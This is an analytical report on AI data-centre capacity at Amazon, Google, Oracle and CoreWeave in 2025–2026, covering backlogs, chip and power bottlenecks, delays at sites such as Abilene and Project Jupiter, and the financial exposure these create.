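Amazon had not yet installed most of the capacity it had sold for 2027. Because Amazon buys servers late, a customer who reserved capacity for late 2027 had mainly secured future space and power and a place in the queue for chips. If a building opens late, Amazon will be unable to deliver some of the capacity it sold on time.

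The remark also applied to large blocks of capacity. An AI laboratory that asked for 200 megawatts in October 2026 would probably have had to wait until at least 2028. A small company that wanted eight accelerators for a week could still try EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers on demand, or pay to use AI models through Bedrock, where Amazon runs the machines. Amazon keeps some capacity for both services, although Jassy acknowledged that it cannot meet every request.

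Jassy said Amazon would not take capacity from existing AWS customers to serve AI buyers, just as it had refused to sell all of its Graviton capacity to two customers. On the October earnings call he said Amazon had planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters. According to Millward, he could see demand for deals of hundreds of megawatts or more into 2029, but was still saving "a fair bit of capacity". Amazon could probably sell this reserve to a large laboratory on a five-year contract.

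AI services made up only about 15 percent of AWS's revenue in mid-2026, or just over $25 billion a year. "Sold out" is therefore weak evidence about ordinary computing and storage, which still bring in most of the revenue.

### Power, chips and memory

In October 2025 Jassy said power was the main bottleneck and that it might later shift to chips, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. By February 2026 Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026, as StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* shows. In April Jassy called the older Trainium2 "largely sold out".

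AWS rents out the chip, the building and the electricity together, so Trainium could sell out because Amazon has too few chips or too few powered buildings to run them in. Selling out therefore does not prove that the bottleneck had moved to chips.

Memory prices became a problem for Amazon before memory supply did. In April Jassy said memory costs had "skyrocketed" because suppliers could not meet demand. He said memory was not limiting Amazon's capacity because the company had seen the shortage coming in 2025 and secured a large supply. He thought the shortage might even help AWS, because suppliers were favouring their biggest customers and some companies that ran their own servers were moving to the cloud.

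In July Amazon raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion. It spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The plan covers warehouses, robots and satellites as well as AWS. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy attributed the $20 billion increase to memory costs. The extra money therefore pays mostly for more expensive equipment, not for 10 percent more capacity. Jassy said on the same call that AWS would still be short of capacity in 2026, and probably in 2027.

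Long contracts leave Amazon exposed to rising memory prices. Jassy said in July that the price in a signed agreement holds for the length of the contract, and that only new agreements can reflect higher costs. If a customer signs in January 2026 for capacity that opens a year later, Amazon fixes the rent in January but buys the servers in the autumn, after memory has become more expensive. Unless the contract allows for this, Amazon pays the extra cost.

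Money could also become a limit, although Jassy says Amazon can afford its plans. In the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on its operations and investments than it took in, whereas a year earlier it had a surplus of $14.8 billion. It has borrowed in 2026 and expects to spend "meaningfully more" on capital projects in 2027.

Quarterly spending is a poor guide to how quickly AWS is adding capacity. Amazon spent $53.1 billion in the June quarter and $75.9 billion in the September quarter, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the October call. Its total for the first nine months was about $172 billion. If Amazon keeps to its plan, it will spend only about $48 billion in the last quarter, over a third less than in the September quarter. Construction is unlikely to slow that much, so the timing of purchases and payments probably explains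 most of the drop.

### Are accelerators waiting at Amazon?

One accelerator every 14 seconds is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. At 40,000 to 50,000 accelerators per 100 megawatts, a year's installations would need 4.5 to 5.6 gigawatts, somewhat more than the 3.9 gigawatts Amazon added in 2025, and ordinary servers need power too. But most of the AI chips Amazon installs are Trainium, which may need less power than the Nvidia chips behind that estimate, and Amazon may be adding power faster in 2026. The rate is plausible for a company connecting chips about as fast as it can power them.

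AWS's revenue supports the claim that customers use the chips soon after installation. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nscale, about $23,000 per chip per year over five years, three months of installations would add around $13 billion to annual revenue, though Trainium probably rents for less than the Nvidia GB300s in that deal. AWS's annualised AI revenue rose by roughly $10 billion between the March and June quarters, from just over $15 billion to just over $25 billion. That is about the increase one would expect if customers were renting most of the new chips, although the comparison is rough because Jassy gave the 14-second installation rate a quarter later.

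AWS's operating margin rose from about 35 percent in the September 2025 quarter to 39 percent a year later. This also suggests that AWS does not have a large number of installed but unrented accelerators, because their depreciation would have lowered the margin.

AWS sold short-term capacity on an older generation of Trainium for more in the September 2026 quarter than in the first half of the year, according to 鲍. This is stronger evidence that AWS doesn't have many unused accelerators, since a surplus would make it hard to raise the price of old ones.

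However, all of this evidence concerns chips that Amazon has already installed, while the chips Nadella described were still in inventory. Microsoft's case suggests that a company can rent out every machine it installs and still have others in a warehouse. Amazon's February statement that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips does not rule this out, because "landed" could include chips that had arrived but were not yet running.

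Amazon's habit of buying servers late is a better reason to doubt that it has a large stockpile. It also owns most of its capacity or holds it on long leases, which probably gives it more warning of delays than a company that relies on neoclouds. Jassy said cloud providers that use neoclouds have operating margins about 35 percentage points lower than those with long data centre leases. A drop that large would eliminate nearly all of AWS's profit at its current margin.

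A company of Amazon's size will always have some chips waiting to be installed. If it installs one accelerator every 14 seconds, and each waits an average of a month after delivery, about 185,000 would be in storage or transit even if every building opened on time. An outsider would need to know how long chips wait, and why, to distinguish this stock from one caused by a shortage of powered buildings.

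### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon plans to start selling Trainium chips for use outside its own cloud at the end of 2027. In April he had said there was a good chance Amazon would sell racks of the chips within a couple of years, and in July he said it was discussing this with customers.

Buyers of Amazon's chips would supply their own buildings and electricity, so if Amazon has more chips than it can power, it can sell the surplus without waiting for another data centre. But if chips are scarcer than buildings, every rack it sells leaves one fewer for AWS. Jassy said in April that Amazon would have to decide how many chips to sell as racks and how many to allocate to existing customers.

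Jassy explained the plan by saying that customers kept asking for Trainium outside AWS, and Amazon might want to sell it more widely even if its own data centres could use every chip. The plan could also mean that Amazon expects chips to be easier to get than powered buildings by the end of 2027.

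## Google: a backlog that includes chips for other companies' buildings

Google already sells its own accelerators to customers who install them outside its cloud, and Amazon plans to start doing the same with its chips at the end of 2027. Google Cloud's backlog includes Google's chip sales as well as ordinary cloud contracts, but only the cloud contracts require Google to provide a building.

### The jump in early 2026

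Google Cloud's backlog grew 46 percent in one quarter to $155 billion in September 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later it was about 3.6 times as large.

| Quarter ending | Backlog | Increase in the quarter | Google Cloud revenue | Backlog in years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $155bn | $49bn | $15.2bn | 2.6 |
| December 2025 | $240bn | $85bn | $17.7bn | 3.4 |
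| March 2026 | $462bn | $222bn | $20.0bn | 5.8 |
| June 2026 | $514bn | $52bn | $24.8bn | 5.2 |
| September 2026 | About $562bn | About $48bn | $30.7bn | 4.6 |

The last backlog figure is an estimate. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports a backlog of $567.7 billion for all of Alphabet. About $5.6 billion of Alphabet's June backlog was outside Google Cloud, and the estimate uses the same amount for September.

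More than half of the year's backlog growth came in the March quarter, when Alphabet changed what it counts. It added TPU systems and contracts with an original term of a year or less, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the June quarter. Amazon excludes such short contracts, so the two companies' totals are not quite comparable.

When an analyst asked in April how the March backlog divided between chips and cloud services, Ashkenazi said only that most of it was still agreements for Google Cloud Platform, the business that rents out computing and sells access to AI models. TPU systems therefore made up less than $231 billion. If ordinary contracts added between $50 billion and $85 billion in the March quarter, as they did in the quarters on either side, the remaining $137 billion to $172 billion of that quarter's increase came from TPU systems, short contracts and unusually large cloud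 deals. The same analyst referred to "$100 billion deals" with AI companies, and one of those could account for most of the remainder. Pichai declined to discuss individual contracts.

Alphabet's September backlog includes a newer contract worth $16.8 billion with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, according to Rijo's article. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Crux AI will offer TPU systems to its own customers. If the companies signed the contract in the September quarter, it made up about a third of that quarter's increase in backlog.

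Since March, Google Cloud's revenue has grown faster than its backlog. It rose 103 percent in the year to September, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon's backlog was still growing faster than its revenue.

### How fast capacity must arrive

In April Ashkenazi expected just over half of the $462 billion to become revenue in the 24 months to the end of March 2028. That is about $235 billion, an average of $29 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's total revenue in the March quarter was $20 billion, including revenue from customers who had made no commitment.

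However, this schedule overstates how many data centres Google needs by 2028. Alphabet expected to record a small part of its TPU system revenue in late 2026 and the vast majority in 2027, so nearly all of it falls within the 24 months. The larger the share of TPU systems in the backlog, the less of the $235 billion comes from cloud services, the part that needs Google's buildings.

The table below uses three values for the TPU systems. All three cases assume that two-thirds of Google Cloud's March revenue came from contracts in the backlog and that this revenue grows by the same amount every quarter. They also assume that all the growth comes from renting out accelerators at the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nscale, which works out at roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

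| TPU systems in the March backlog | Cloud services due by March 2028 | Average per quarter | Extra capacity needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $185bn | $23bn | About 7 GW |
| $100bn | $135bn | $17bn | About 2.5 GW |
| $150bn | $85bn | $11bn | None |

In the first case, Google would have to add about 3.5 gigawatts a year for these contracts alone, close to the 3.9 gigawatts Amazon added for all purposes in 2025. In the last case, Google could deliver everything due by March 2028 with machines it already had. An investor who doesn't know the split can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

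The second half of the backlog is almost entirely cloud services in all three cases. If TPU systems were worth $100 billion, Google would have to deliver $227 billion of cloud services after March 2028 and would have more than two years to prepare.

Alphabet gave similar guidance for its larger June backlog of $519.5 billion. It expected just over half, or about $265 billion, to become revenue by June 2028, and said the timing depended partly on its own ability to deliver.

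Revenue is also an unreliable guide to how much capacity Google has added. Between the March and September quarters, Google Cloud's annualised revenue rose by about $43 billion. To earn that by renting out accelerators at Nscale's price, Google would have needed to add more than four gigawatts of them in six months, which is more than Amazon added in all of 2025. Google probably didn't add that much. Some of the growth came from sales of TPU systems, which Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, called "a meaningful contributor". He said the cloud platform still brought in the vast majority of revenue, and that growth without the TPU sales was very strong. Google can also earn more per gigawatt from customers who use its Gemini models than from renting out bare accelerators, because those customers pay for the model as well as the chip time.

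### Who provides the building

Kurian describes a TPU system as a complete assembly of hardware, system software and optical networking, but the buyer still has to find a site with enough electricity and cooling to run it. Pichai said in April that some of the demand came from financial trading firms that wanted TPUs in their own data centres, and some from leading AI laboratories. Google is also offering the systems through other providers, including Oracle.

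Alphabet generally records revenue from a TPU system's hardware, minus an allowance for returns, when control passes to the customer. It spreads revenue from support and extended warranties over the service period.

Suppose a customer orders $1 billion of TPU hardware and takes control of it in March 2027, but its building has no electricity until September. Google records the $1 billion as revenue in March and removes it from the backlog, while the chips sit idle for six months at the customer's expense. If the customer instead rented the same TPUs in a Google building that was six months late, Google would own the idle chips and earn nothing from them until September.

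Selling the chips gets more accelerators running sooner only if the buyer has powered space that Google lacks. A bank with a half-empty data centre may have that space, but a cloud provider that buys thousands of racks will probably need new buildings and, like Google, have to wait for transformers and grid connections.

Google also bears some of the financial risk of other companies' data centres and power equipment, for which it had given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar commitments by September 2026, according to Rijo. If a tenant stops paying for one of these data centres, Google may have to pay instead. Some of the buildings may house TPUs that Google has sold. Google's backing may help a customer get a lease it could not get otherwise, but Google then depends on that customer's success even after the customer has paid for the chips.

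### What is in the inventory

Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.44 billion at the end of 2025 to $9.99 billion in June 2026 and $13.31 billion in September. Because the company is short of computing capacity, the increase could look like a stockpile of chips that it lacks the electricity to run.

Inventory in a company's accounts, however, means goods for sale. Alphabet's is mainly hardware for TPU systems that it intends to sell, along with devices such as Pixel phones, and includes components and partly assembled products. Chips that Google buys for its own data centres count as property and equipment, which rose from $247 billion to $321 billion in the first half of 2026. If Google had accelerators waiting for one of its own buildings, as Microsoft did, they would be included in that much larger figure, and an outsider could not identify them.

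Phones probably explain little of the increase. The whole inventory, phones included, was worth only $2.44 billion in December, so even doubling the phone stock before Christmas would account for less than a quarter of the rise. According to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026), Alphabet said that unsold TPU systems had tied up some of its cash and that other factors had also contributed.

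The "unsold" systems may already have buyers, because a system remains in inventory until the customer takes control of it, even if the customer signed a contract months earlier. Since Alphabet expected to deliver most of its TPU orders in 2027, it would need to buy parts and assemble systems during 2026. If the orders were worth $100 billion and the hardware cost half that to make, the $10.9 billion increase in inventory would cover about 11 weeks of deliveries at an even pace through 2027. That is a normal amount of stock for a manufacturer about to start shipping on that scale.

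Most of the inventory is therefore probably hardware that Google is building or holding for delivery. Some of it could be finished systems waiting for a customer's building, if the contract lets the buyer postpone delivery until the building has power. But Alphabet does not mention late buildings or power shortages when it describes its inventory, and the planned 2027 deliveries are enough to explain the increase.

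The 2027 accounts should make this clearer. If customers take their systems on schedule, TPU revenue will rise sharply and Google will keep selling through its inventory. Rising inventory and disappointing TPU revenue would suggest that customers were not ready or that Google had built too many systems.

Building this inventory also uses cash, which Alphabet does not count as capital expenditure because hardware held for sale is not a long-lived asset. In the September quarter Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, $9.1 billion more than its operations generated. Its inventory grew by $3.3 billion in the same quarter. If Alphabet paid for all of that increase within the quarter, the increase accounts for more than a third of the $9.1 billion shortfall.

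### Google's own shortage

When an analyst asked in February 2026 what worried Alphabet's executives, Pichai named computing capacity first, and listed power, land and the supply chain as constraints. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), he said he expected the company to remain short of supply throughout the year. He added that how much of the gap it could close in 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years.

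In April Pichai said Google Cloud's revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. He did not name any customers Google could not serve, say how much revenue it had lost, or identify a building that was late. His statement is good evidence of a shortage, but not of which input caused it.

He said that when capacity is scarce, Google starts with what its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, needs to train leading models, because Google's other products depend on those models. It then plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud business using long-range forecasts and expected returns. Google's cloud revenue therefore depends partly on how much computing capacity the company keeps for itself, as Microsoft's does.

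By July, Google was also using other companies' capacity, including SpaceX's. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a Chinese translation, records that Google treated this as a costly stopgap for large customers. Like Microsoft's use of Amazon's cloud, this is evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show whether Google lacked chips, buildings or electricity.

Google has traditionally relied less on landlords than Microsoft has. Ashkenazi said in February that the company builds most of its data centres itself and leases only occasionally. In March it completed its purchase of Intersect, which develops data centre and energy infrastructure. But by September it had signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started, according to Rijo's article. Google will therefore depend more on other developers finishing on time.

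Alphabet has also raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026. In February it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. By July the top of the range was $205 billion, according to *Google goes cash flow negative for the first time* (James, 2026). Given the delay Pichai described, much of this money will add capacity only in later years. Software can help sooner. Google cut the cost of serving each unit of Gemini use by 78 percent during 2025. If that cost is mostly computing, the same machines could handle about four and a half times as much use at the end of the year as at the start.

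Like Amazon's plan to sell Trainium, Google's sale of accelerators during a shortage hints that powered buildings are scarcer than chips.

The hint is weak, because Google has other reasons to sell. Pichai said the sales bring economies of scale that help pay for the next generation of chips. Some buyers also want the hardware on their own premises, and might have bought another company's chips if Google had only offered TPUs for rent in its cloud.

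## Oracle: contracts with OpenAI that depend on unfinished sites

Oracle's backlog is larger than Amazon's or Google's, although its cloud business is much smaller. At the end of August 2026, it had $664 billion of signed work still to deliver, according to Oracle (2026). Its cloud revenue for the three months to August was $11.6 billion, about a quarter of what AWS earned in the three months to September. At that rate, Oracle's backlog is equal to more than 14 years of cloud revenue, compared with 3.1 years for Amazon and 4.6 for Google. It is equal to 8.6 years of Oracle's total revenue, which includes its old software business.

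### How the backlog grew

Most of the increase came in a single quarter. Oracle's backlog rose from about $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later, after the company signed four large contracts with three customers. Press reports put OpenAI's contract at about $300 billion, which would be about 95 percent of that quarter's increase.

OpenAI gave a similar figure in September 2025, when it announced five new data centre sites and said its 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle represented over $300 billion over the next five years. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, found neither that figure nor a breakdown of the backlog by customer in Oracle's filings. The closest disclosure is a June 2025 filing about one contract with an unnamed customer, worth more than $30 billion a year from Oracle's 2028 fiscal year, which begins in June 2027. If that customer is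 OpenAI and the payments stay near $30 billion a year, Oracle would take about ten years to earn $300 billion. Earning it in five would require an average of $60 billion a year, so the contract may cover only part of the agreement.

The last column below assumes that OpenAI's commitment added exactly $300 billion to the backlog by August 2025, and that Oracle has delivered none of it.

| End of | Backlog | OpenAI's approximate share |
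|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $138bn | Unknown |
| August 2025 | $455bn | 66% |
| November 2025 | $523bn | 57% |
| May 2026 | $638bn | 47% |
| August 2026 | $664bn | 45% |

OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog has probably fallen since 2025 as other customers signed up. Oracle named Meta and Nvidia among the customers that made new commitments in the November 2025 quarter. The share could also be lower because Oracle has started delivering, or higher if OpenAI has signed other contracts.

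Oracle expects only 13 percent of its $664 billion backlog, or about $86 billion, to become revenue within a year (Mark, 2026, *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*). Microsoft expected about 30 percent of a similar total to do so. A larger share of Oracle's backlog than of Microsoft's therefore depends on data centres that are not yet running.

### The Abilene campus

The campus at Abilene, Texas, is the most advanced of the large sites Oracle is equipping for OpenAI. It is part of Stargate, a data centre programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Lancium, a Texas energy company, developed the land, and the data centre developer Crusoe put up the eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

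Electricity comes from the Texas grid and from gas turbines that Crusoe installed at the site. Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centres, puts the turbines' initial capacity at 360 megawatts and says Crusoe took 13 months to build the gas plant.

Each building supplies about 103 megawatts to computing equipment. Epoch AI uses satellite images, building filings and company statements to estimate when each one opened. The planned dates come from building filings and permits.

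| Buildings | Planned | Running by | Total computing power | Main evidence for opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | Late September 2025 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement, satellite image |
| 2 | December 2025 | Late December 2025 | 206 MW | Building filing, satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026 | Late May 2026 | 412 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 5 and 6 | — | 10 September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement |
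| 7 and 8 | — | 1 November 2026 | 824 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |

The firmest figure is from September, when co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said on Oracle's earnings call that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to the customer. He gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's November estimate assumes that finishing Building 8 took as long as finishing Building 3 had from a similar stage, so the campus may not have been complete by then.

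Buildings 3 and 4 missed their planned date by somewhere between two and five months. They looked finished in a satellite image from March 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, and in April Oracle still described only 200 megawatts as operational. In June, Oracle said it had delivered 42 percent of the campus, according to The Next Web. That is about 346 megawatts, or a little over three buildings, so Epoch AI's date for the fourth is probably too early. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that neither building was online in June. Oracle may have counted individual halls that Crusoe did not.

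Oracle's chip deliveries roughly match its account of the buildings. It had delivered more than 96,000 Nvidia chips to Abilene by December 2025. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Magouyrk said Oracle delivered 131,000 more in the quarter to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That makes about 296,000 chips, excluding any delivered over the winter. Epoch AI expects the first building to hold about 50,000, so six like it would hold about 300,000. OpenAI is also using the site, where Magouyrk said it trained GPT-6 Astra.

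A shortage of grid equipment probably did not delay the last four buildings. The campus has a 200-megawatt substation and a newer one-gigawatt substation that looked complete by July 2026. Together they can carry 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than all eight buildings would need at Epoch AI's peak overhead factor of 1.4. In July the last four buildings had roofs, but workers were still fitting out the interiors.

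Abilene was also slower than a comparable site. Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as work began at Abilene. Cleanview estimates that the New Carlisle campus passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

### The reported delays

On 12 December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025) attributes the delays largely to shortages of labour and materials, citing unnamed people familiar with the work. The article does not identify the sites.

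Oracle denied the report the same day. It told CNBC that no site it needed to meet its contractual commitments had been delayed, and that it had agreed the timelines with OpenAI, according to Particle.news' *Oracle Denies Reported Delays to OpenAI Data Centers After Shares Fall*. Magouyrk had said that Abilene was on track.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose Oracle planned to finish a site in October 2027, but its contract with OpenAI gave it until June 2028. If a shortage of electricians delayed the opening to March 2028, Bloomberg's sources would call the site five months late, and Oracle could still say it had met its commitments. Oracle and OpenAI could also have agreed a new timetable. Without the contract or the original schedule, an outsider cannot tell which happened.

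Jonathan Koomey, a data centre researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the shortages were plausible and that one site likely to be affected was Project Jupiter, a very large campus in New Mexico. The project did run into trouble in 2026, but for a different reason.

### Other sites in 2026

Oracle plans to power Project Jupiter with 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pipeline to supply them was due in August 2026 but was delayed to February 2027 after New Mexico twice refused its route.

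In September Oracle sent the developer, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl, a force majeure notice. A force majeure clause excuses a company from a contractual obligation because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle wanted the right to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 target, and was not trying to leave the deal. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments.

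A pipeline that opens in February 2027 would still be ready well before 2028, so Oracle could be right about the schedule. But the state has rejected the route twice, and Oracle is preparing for another delay. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle might truck in gas at about four times the cost of pipeline gas. Oracle has been trucking gas to a data centre near Salt Lake City for more than a year.

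In Wisconsin, the developer Vantage is building a Stargate campus for Oracle that was due to open in the second half of 2027. It may miss that date because regulators have not yet approved the equipment needed to connect it to the grid, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), which reports an analysis by Aterio.

Vantage is also building a campus in Shackelford County, about 20 kilometres from Abilene, for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. It had no computing power online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Magouyrk said in September that it was progressing well. Epoch AI expects the campus to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, which is consistent with Bloomberg's story but does not show that Oracle ever planned to finish in 2027.

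The clearest cancellation was at Abilene. OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Microsoft, which was itself short of powered buildings, then agreed with the expansion's developer, Crusoe, to use the expansion's land, a 900-megawatt site next to the campus.

Meanwhile, Oracle's total deliveries sped up. Magouyrk said the company had delivered 850 megawatts with more than 300,000 GPUs since the end of May, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter and 73 percent of its total for the previous year. More than half of those GPUs went to sites other than Abilene. Oracle can evidently open data centres quickly, but this is little evidence that it can get gas to New Mexico or a grid connection in Wisconsin.

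### What a late building costs Oracle

Oracle mostly rents its data centres and buys the equipment in them. In November 2025 it had committed to $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, generally for 15 to 19 years, according to TechRadar. A quarter earlier, the figure was $100 billion, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*.

Oracle also had $125 billion in borrowings at the end of August 2026. Its interest expense for the quarter was $1.4 billion, 55 percent more than a year earlier. The rate on its new 30-year bonds rose from 5.95 percent in September 2025 to 6.70 percent in February 2026, according to capefearadvisors.

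Suppose Oracle is equipping a building with 50,000 chips, as many as one building at Abilene holds. At Epoch AI's typical prices, the hardware would cost about $3 billion and the building about $1.4 billion. Oracle borrows the $3 billion at 6 percent a year and pays the landlord 10 percent of the building's cost in annual rent. The customer pays what Microsoft agreed to pay Nscale, about $23,000 per chip per year. The building is ready on time, but its power supply arrives six months late.

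| Date | Power on time | Power six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Interest starts: $15m a month | Same |
| 1 April 2027 | Rent starts: $12m a month | Same |
| 1 July 2027 | Customer starts paying $95m a month | No payment |
| 1 January 2028 | Customer continues paying | Customer starts paying |
| Interest and rent before first payment | $126m | $288m |
| Customer payments during 2027 | $570m | $0 |

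The delay adds $162 million of interest and rent. Oracle may collect the missing $570 million later if the contract runs for its full term, but it needs another source of cash for 2027.

Oracle's cost depends on the cause of the delay. If the landlord had finished the building six months late, rent would normally have started six months late too, leaving Oracle with $90 million of extra interest. If the building is finished but has no gas, Oracle may owe rent on a building it cannot use, which would explain why it sent the notice in New Mexico. If Oracle learned of the problem in time, it could avoid most of the interest by ordering the chips later.

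Project Jupiter would hold about 17 buildings' worth of this equipment, assuming the same overhead factor of 1.4. If all of it were on site and the power came six months late, the extra interest and rent would be about $2.8 billion, and Oracle would have to wait for $9.7 billion of customer payments. Oracle would probably install the chips in stages, so the actual loss should be smaller.

In its annual report, Oracle (2026) warns more generally that its investments may require large amounts of cash before the capacity earns any revenue, and that its data centre leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price. For example, a 15-year lease could outlast a five-year customer contract by ten years.

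### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to Mark. If its contract with Oracle costs $30 billion a year from mid-2027, the payments would equal 60 percent of that revenue. At $60 billion a year, they would exceed it. OpenAI also has to pay for staff, research and its other cloud contracts, including the $250 billion it has committed to Microsoft, so it will need much higher revenue, more money from investors, or both.

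Critics think Oracle is badly placed to absorb a shortfall. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Barron's that Oracle had the weakest cash position of the major cloud companies, so delays would hurt it more than they would hurt its richer competitors. Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025) reported concerns that Blue Owl was reassessing the risk of such projects and that other financiers would follow. Moody's and S&P had negative outlooks on Oracle's credit rating at the time, although Fitch's was stable.

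Oracle's annual report supports part of this case. It warns that some customers may be highly leveraged, that certain cloud services depend on a few large customers, and that Oracle could be left paying for excess data centres if a key customer failed to pay. One customer may account for nearly half of Oracle's future sales, although none accounted for 10 percent of its revenue in the year to May 2026.

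Oracle says it does not have to finance all of this itself. On its *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, it said customers could bring their own chips and suppliers could lease chips to it, letting it pay for them as money came in. It also promised to keep its investment-grade credit rating. By May 2026, Oracle had $75 billion of prepayments and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts. In the example above, a customer that supplied its own chips would save Oracle all the interest but not the rent.

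This protection is partial. The $75 billion was 12 percent of the backlog, and Oracle did not say how much of it came from OpenAI. In early 2026 Oracle said most of the backlog it added that winter came from contracts of this kind. OpenAI signed its contract earlier, so that contract may rely more on Oracle's own borrowing.

The prepayments also make Oracle's recent cash flow look better. In the quarter to August 2026, it spent $5.4 billion more on operations and capital projects than it took in. Without $11.4 billion of customer prepayments, the gap would have been $16.8 billion. Oracle also raised $20 billion that quarter by selling shares.

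Oracle can comfortably pay its interest for now, since its operating income was 4.7 times its interest expense. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said each project produces strong cash flow soon after it is fully running. Delays therefore matter especially for Oracle, because its ability to repay its debts depends on getting many projects fully running quickly.

Oracle could also rent OpenAI's chips to someone else. Magouyrk said customers were using 97.9 percent of Oracle's GPUs and renewing contracts for older ones at higher prices. But OpenAI is one of the largest buyers in the market that sets those prices. If it ran out of money, demand from other AI companies might fall at the same time. Oracle would have to find new customers for perhaps $30 billion to $60 billion of capacity a year. Even the lower figure is about what Oracle's entire cloud infrastructure business was earning in the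 summer of 2026.

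## CoreWeave: contracted power and active power

CoreWeave rents accelerators to companies that cannot open enough data centres of their own, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. It owns the chips but leases most of its buildings from other developers. Customers that come to CoreWeave because their own buildings are late therefore still depend on those developers to finish on time.

CoreWeave publishes its backlog together with two measures of electrical capacity. Contracted power is all the capacity it has secured, including any not yet available. Active power is the part already connected and able to run servers.

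| End of | Backlog | Contracted power | Active power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $30bn | 2.2 GW | 0.47 GW | 21% |
| September 2025 | $55.6bn | 2.9 GW | 0.59 GW | 20% |
| June 2026 | $104bn | 3.7 GW | 1.5 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | $132.5bn | 4.6 GW | 1.7 GW | 37% |

CoreWeave gave the September 2025 figures on its earnings call that November. It also said active power had risen by 120 megawatts, which implies about 470 megawatts in June. The June 2025 backlog figure comes from Gerut (2025), and the contracted power figure for that month comes from the news site Parameter. The 2026 figures come from another news site, The Energy Mag, and from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

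In the year to September 2026, active power grew by about 188 percent, the backlog by 138 percent and contracted power by 59 percent. Active power grew unevenly, from about 850 megawatts in December 2025 to one gigawatt in March 2026, then by almost 500 megawatts in the next three months.

CoreWeave's September 2026 backlog equals about nine years of revenue at that quarter's rate, three times Amazon's figure. CoreWeave was earning about $9 billion a year per active gigawatt. If it earned the same amount per gigawatt on all 4.6 gigawatts of its contracted power, the backlog would equal a little over three years of revenue.

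CoreWeave's backlog is also broader than RPO because it includes other revenue the company expects. For example, a contract with Nvidia lets CoreWeave interrupt Nvidia's use of the machines and rent them to smaller customers. Nvidia pays for whatever CoreWeave does not resell. Accounting rules exclude the part CoreWeave expects to resell from RPO, but CoreWeave counts it in its backlog.

### What the ratio can show

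CoreWeave signs for sites years before they are due, so the gap of 2.9 gigawatts between its contracted and active power in September 2026 does not measure how much capacity is late. A company with one gigawatt running and two more due in 2028 would have 33 percent of its contracted power active and nothing late. A company with one gigawatt running and 500 megawatts that should have opened last spring would have 67 percent active, even though a third of its contracted power is overdue.

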